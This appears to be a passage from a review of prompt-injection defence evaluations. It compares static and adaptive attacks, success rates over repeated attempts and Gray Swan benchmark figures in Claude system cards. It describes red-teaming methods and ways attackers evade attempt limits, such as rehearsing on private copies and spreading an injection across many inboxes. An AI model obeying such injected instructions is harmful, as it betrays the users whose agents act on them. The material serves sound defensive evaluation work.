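Nasr and colleagues warn against using the table to rank defences, because they tested each one with the procedure from its original paper. The attackers' access also differed. The search against the detectors received each detector's confidence score, which a customer of a finished product might never see. The twelve defences are well known and were chosen for variety, so attack success rates above 90% against ten of them do not give a failure rate for the field.

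The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a different instruction and looks for suspicious similarities between the runs. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without being told about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it, so most of its success came from repeated feedback rather than knowledge of the design. Hiding a defence from an attacker may therefore limit the attack less than expected if queries are unlimited. In image tests, by contrast, defences have sometimes appeared strong almost entirely because the attacker didn't know about them.

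Human attackers were the most successful. In a selected set of scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human participants succeeded in all of them despite having limited information and feedback. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so an attack existed in every case, but a single participant would have done worse. Human effort is also difficult to compare with computation, so a report should give the number of people, their hours and the number of attempts.

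As with image attacks, the researchers object to limiting the attacker's compute, because they want to learn whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that security can rest on computational difficulty, as it does in cryptography, but only if the attack needs more computation than current technology can provide. They don't think a defence should count as secure in that sense if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours.

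### Static and adaptive tests on the same defences

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap when it tested seven prompt-injection defences on two small models using AgentDojo. The static attacker writes the injection in advance and never queries the target. The adaptive attacker watches how the defended agent behaves and revises the injection, but doesn't see inside the model.

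On the model Qwen3-4B, the most successful static attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful of six adaptive attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks than for static ones.

However, the static average comes from 420 test cases and the adaptive average from a "vulnerable subset" of 40, because running the adaptive attacks on the full set would have cost too much. If those 40 cases were already easier to attack, selecting them accounts for part of the 20-point gap. Running the static attacks on the same 40 would show how much. With only 40 cases, the success rate for a single defence also has a standard error of up to eight points.

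The selection should have made the adaptive attacks look stronger, yet they were much less successful than those of Nasr and colleagues. On Qwen3-4B, they succeeded against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign in at most 50% of cases, compared with 71%, 95% and 96% in the earlier study. The underlying models were different, and a small model may simply be unable to complete an attacker's task. The attacks may also have been weaker. Either way, readers can't judge how strong a test was just because it is called "adaptive".

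He and colleagues also propose a defence, which trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's task. The six adaptive attacks succeeded against it at an average rate of 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other. If each attack ran on 40 cases, these averages correspond to 7 and 9 successes out of 240. But a real attacker could try all six attacks on the same case. If the 7 successes were on different cases, the attacker would have broken 7 of 40, or 17.5%. Counting the cases broken by at least one attack, as image evaluations do, would give the actual rate.

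An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it does very little. He and colleagues therefore measure how often the agent still completes the user's task, with and without an attack. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) report in *RAISED* that adding a detector to the model Gemma reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 16.1%, but also reduced the share of users' tasks completed under attack from 64.0% to 42.9%.

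### When the optimiser finds nothing

RAISED is a defence that trains a model to behave the same way when a text contains an injection as it would without one. On Gemma, it reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 39.5% to 1.0% and raised task completion under attack to 80.5%.

In October 2026, Dhouib and colleagues reported that they had also tried PISmith, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to improve injections against a particular model. For most combinations of model and defence, its reward stayed at zero throughout, so the optimiser had no partial successes to build on and no signal for distinguishing better attacks from worse ones.

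They left these runs out of the results rather than presenting them as strong evidence for RAISED, explaining that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". They limit their claims to static attacks and call robustness to adaptive attacks an open question.

This reading is right because a reward that is always zero gives the optimiser no direction for improvement, just as a zero gradient gives PGD none. The remedies are also similar. An evaluator could first run the attack on the undefended model. Fixed attacks had succeeded against undefended Gemma 39.5% of the time, so earning no reward there would mean the optimiser was failing. The evaluator could also start from attacks that already work on the undefended model, or reward partial progress. Dhouib and colleagues considered changes to PISmith's procedure outside the scope of their work, but an adaptive evaluation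 usually requires such changes.

### Success after repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, as for restarts:

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
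| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A defence that stops 99% of attempts lets at least one through 63% of the time when an attacker tries 100 times. To keep that figure below 1%, it would have to stop about 99.99% of attempts.

Small tests can't establish rates this low. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

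Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. One reason is that some targets are much easier than others. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time in 5 out of 100 scenarios and never in the other 95. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each scenario the attacker has succeeded in only those 5, while the formula would have predicted about 63.

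Attackers can also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) measured this with an automated attacker that tried to extract three secrets from a model's hidden instructions. The attacker sent ten attacks per round and used the replies to write the next ten.

After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, it had not fully broken any of five defences that used extra instructions or screened the input. It eventually broke all five, between rounds 39 and 277. The leaks didn't grow steadily. Each defence leaked almost nothing for a long time, then gave up most or all of the protected information in a single round. An evaluator who stopped at round 25 and extrapolated from the leaks so far would have missed this completely. (Each defence seems to have had only one such campaign,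 so the exact rounds, and the order in which the defences fell, may owe a lot to chance.)

A filter outside the model blocked any reply that contained text from the hidden instructions, and it let nothing through in three campaigns of 5,000 attacks. However, the filter and the scoring both looked for exact matches, so both would have missed a secret revealed in altered form. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, whose product the paper recommends for checking such defences.

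They conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but one of their results doesn't fit that conclusion. When they combined all the other defences and removed the filter, 5,000 attacks produced 23 minor leaks and no complete secrets.

Because of these effects, an evaluator should measure success after k attempts directly. If an attacker makes n attempts on a scenario and c of them succeed, the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes a success is:

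1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 200 attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 75%. The evaluator calculates this for each scenario and then averages the results, so that easy scenarios don't hide hard ones. The formula doesn't account for the order of the attempts. If the attacker learns between attempts, the evaluator should instead plot the share of scenarios broken so far after each attempt, as is done with queries in a black-box image attack.

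### What system cards report

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. VentureBeat compared the cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 and found a "fundamental split" in how the two companies approached security testing, with Anthropic relying on attack success rates over campaigns of 200 attempts.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives late-2025 figures from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The gap at 100 attempts suggests that many targets resisted however often the attacker tried.

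Results for an agent that operates a computer through its screen departed even further from what independent attempts would produce. VentureBeat reports that, according to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on this agent succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79%.

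In September 2026, Anthropic published a card for Claude Fable 5.1 that gives results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts, on a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has since released a newer model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the September figures describe the previous version.

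Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only five of 7,124 runs, so the true success rate could easily be half or double the reported one. The attacks were also static. Gray Swan collected them from public competitions and kept those that worked on many models, but nobody had tuned them against Fable 5.1.

A change of attacks can alter such a figure considerably. In an earlier card, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rate for the same model was 4.8%. (The handling of some blocked requests had changed as well, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.)

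The September card also includes tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. It made 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did:

| Model | Earlier attacker, attempts | Earlier attacker, scenarios | Stronger attacker, attempts | Stronger attacker, scenarios |
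|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

(All three models were using extended reasoning, and Anthropic had switched off its additional safeguards against prompt injection.)

Opus 5 looked more robust than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but much less robust than Fable 5.1 against the stronger one. A test with too few PGD iterations can similarly reverse the order of two image defences. Even the stronger attacker may not be the worst case, because Gray Swan trained the earlier one on older models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. An attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might do better.

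The Fable 5.1 figures partly describe the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers when a safety classifier blocks a request. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on one of those replies. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a success. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, since the classifier may have diverted the more dangerous attacks. But customers get the combined system, so its attack success rate is the relevant one for them.

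### When a limited attacker is a fair assumption

Anthropic argues that the Shade tests give the attacker advantages that real attackers usually lack. They don't know the details of the target deployment, and repeated attempts increase their chance of being detected. Companies can also limit queries, ban accounts and monitor for suspicious behaviour.

These limits can greatly affect the results. Anthropic's additional safeguard inspects text from tools before the model acts on it. Against the stronger attacker, it reduced the success rate per attempt on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. The safeguard therefore helps a lot if an attacker has only one attempt, but very little if they have 200. Reporting only the number of broken scenarios would leave out the drop in the success rate per attempt.

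Bans can be just as important. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and each failure has a 10% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker's chance of success before a ban is then:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 9%

Without bans, an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed. Bans lower that chance, but it is still 62% for an attacker with ten accounts, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open new ones.

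Nasr and colleagues ask whether a defence can be broken at all, while Anthropic's argument concerns how often that will happen in use. Both are reasonable questions, but an attempt limit belongs in the answer only if the attacker really faces it. There are several ways around one:

- **Practising elsewhere.** Someone planning a prompt injection can open an account, build a similar agent and test attacks on it privately. The victim's system may then see a single, well-rehearsed attempt.
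- **Spreading attempts across victims.** Anthropic's own example is an email sent to a thousand inboxes, each read by an agent. If each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of following the hidden instructions, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, and no inbox has received more than one attempt.
- **Sharing successes.** Once one person finds a jailbreak that works, others can use it at the first attempt until the developer blocks it.
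- **Running a copy.** Nobody can ban or monitor an attacker who has downloaded the model. Even if the defended version is private, the attacker may be able to train a close substitute when the original model and the defence's code are public, as they are for RAISED.

It is fair to assume a limited attacker when the model is private, accounts are hard to replace, and practice attempts would attract attention. A jailbreak attempt on a closely monitored service can meet these conditions, because the attacker has to send the forbidden request to the company that is looking for it. A prompt injection is less likely to meet them, because the attacker can practise with a harmless goal instead of the real one. If anyone can download the model, there is no basis for limiting the number of attempts.

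The evaluator should also include the limit in the test instead of assuming it. If a company says it bans accounts after suspicious behaviour, the simulated attacker should face those bans, know about them and be free to slow down or switch accounts. Otherwise the test may miss the kind of evasion that defeated the query monitor for image classifiers.
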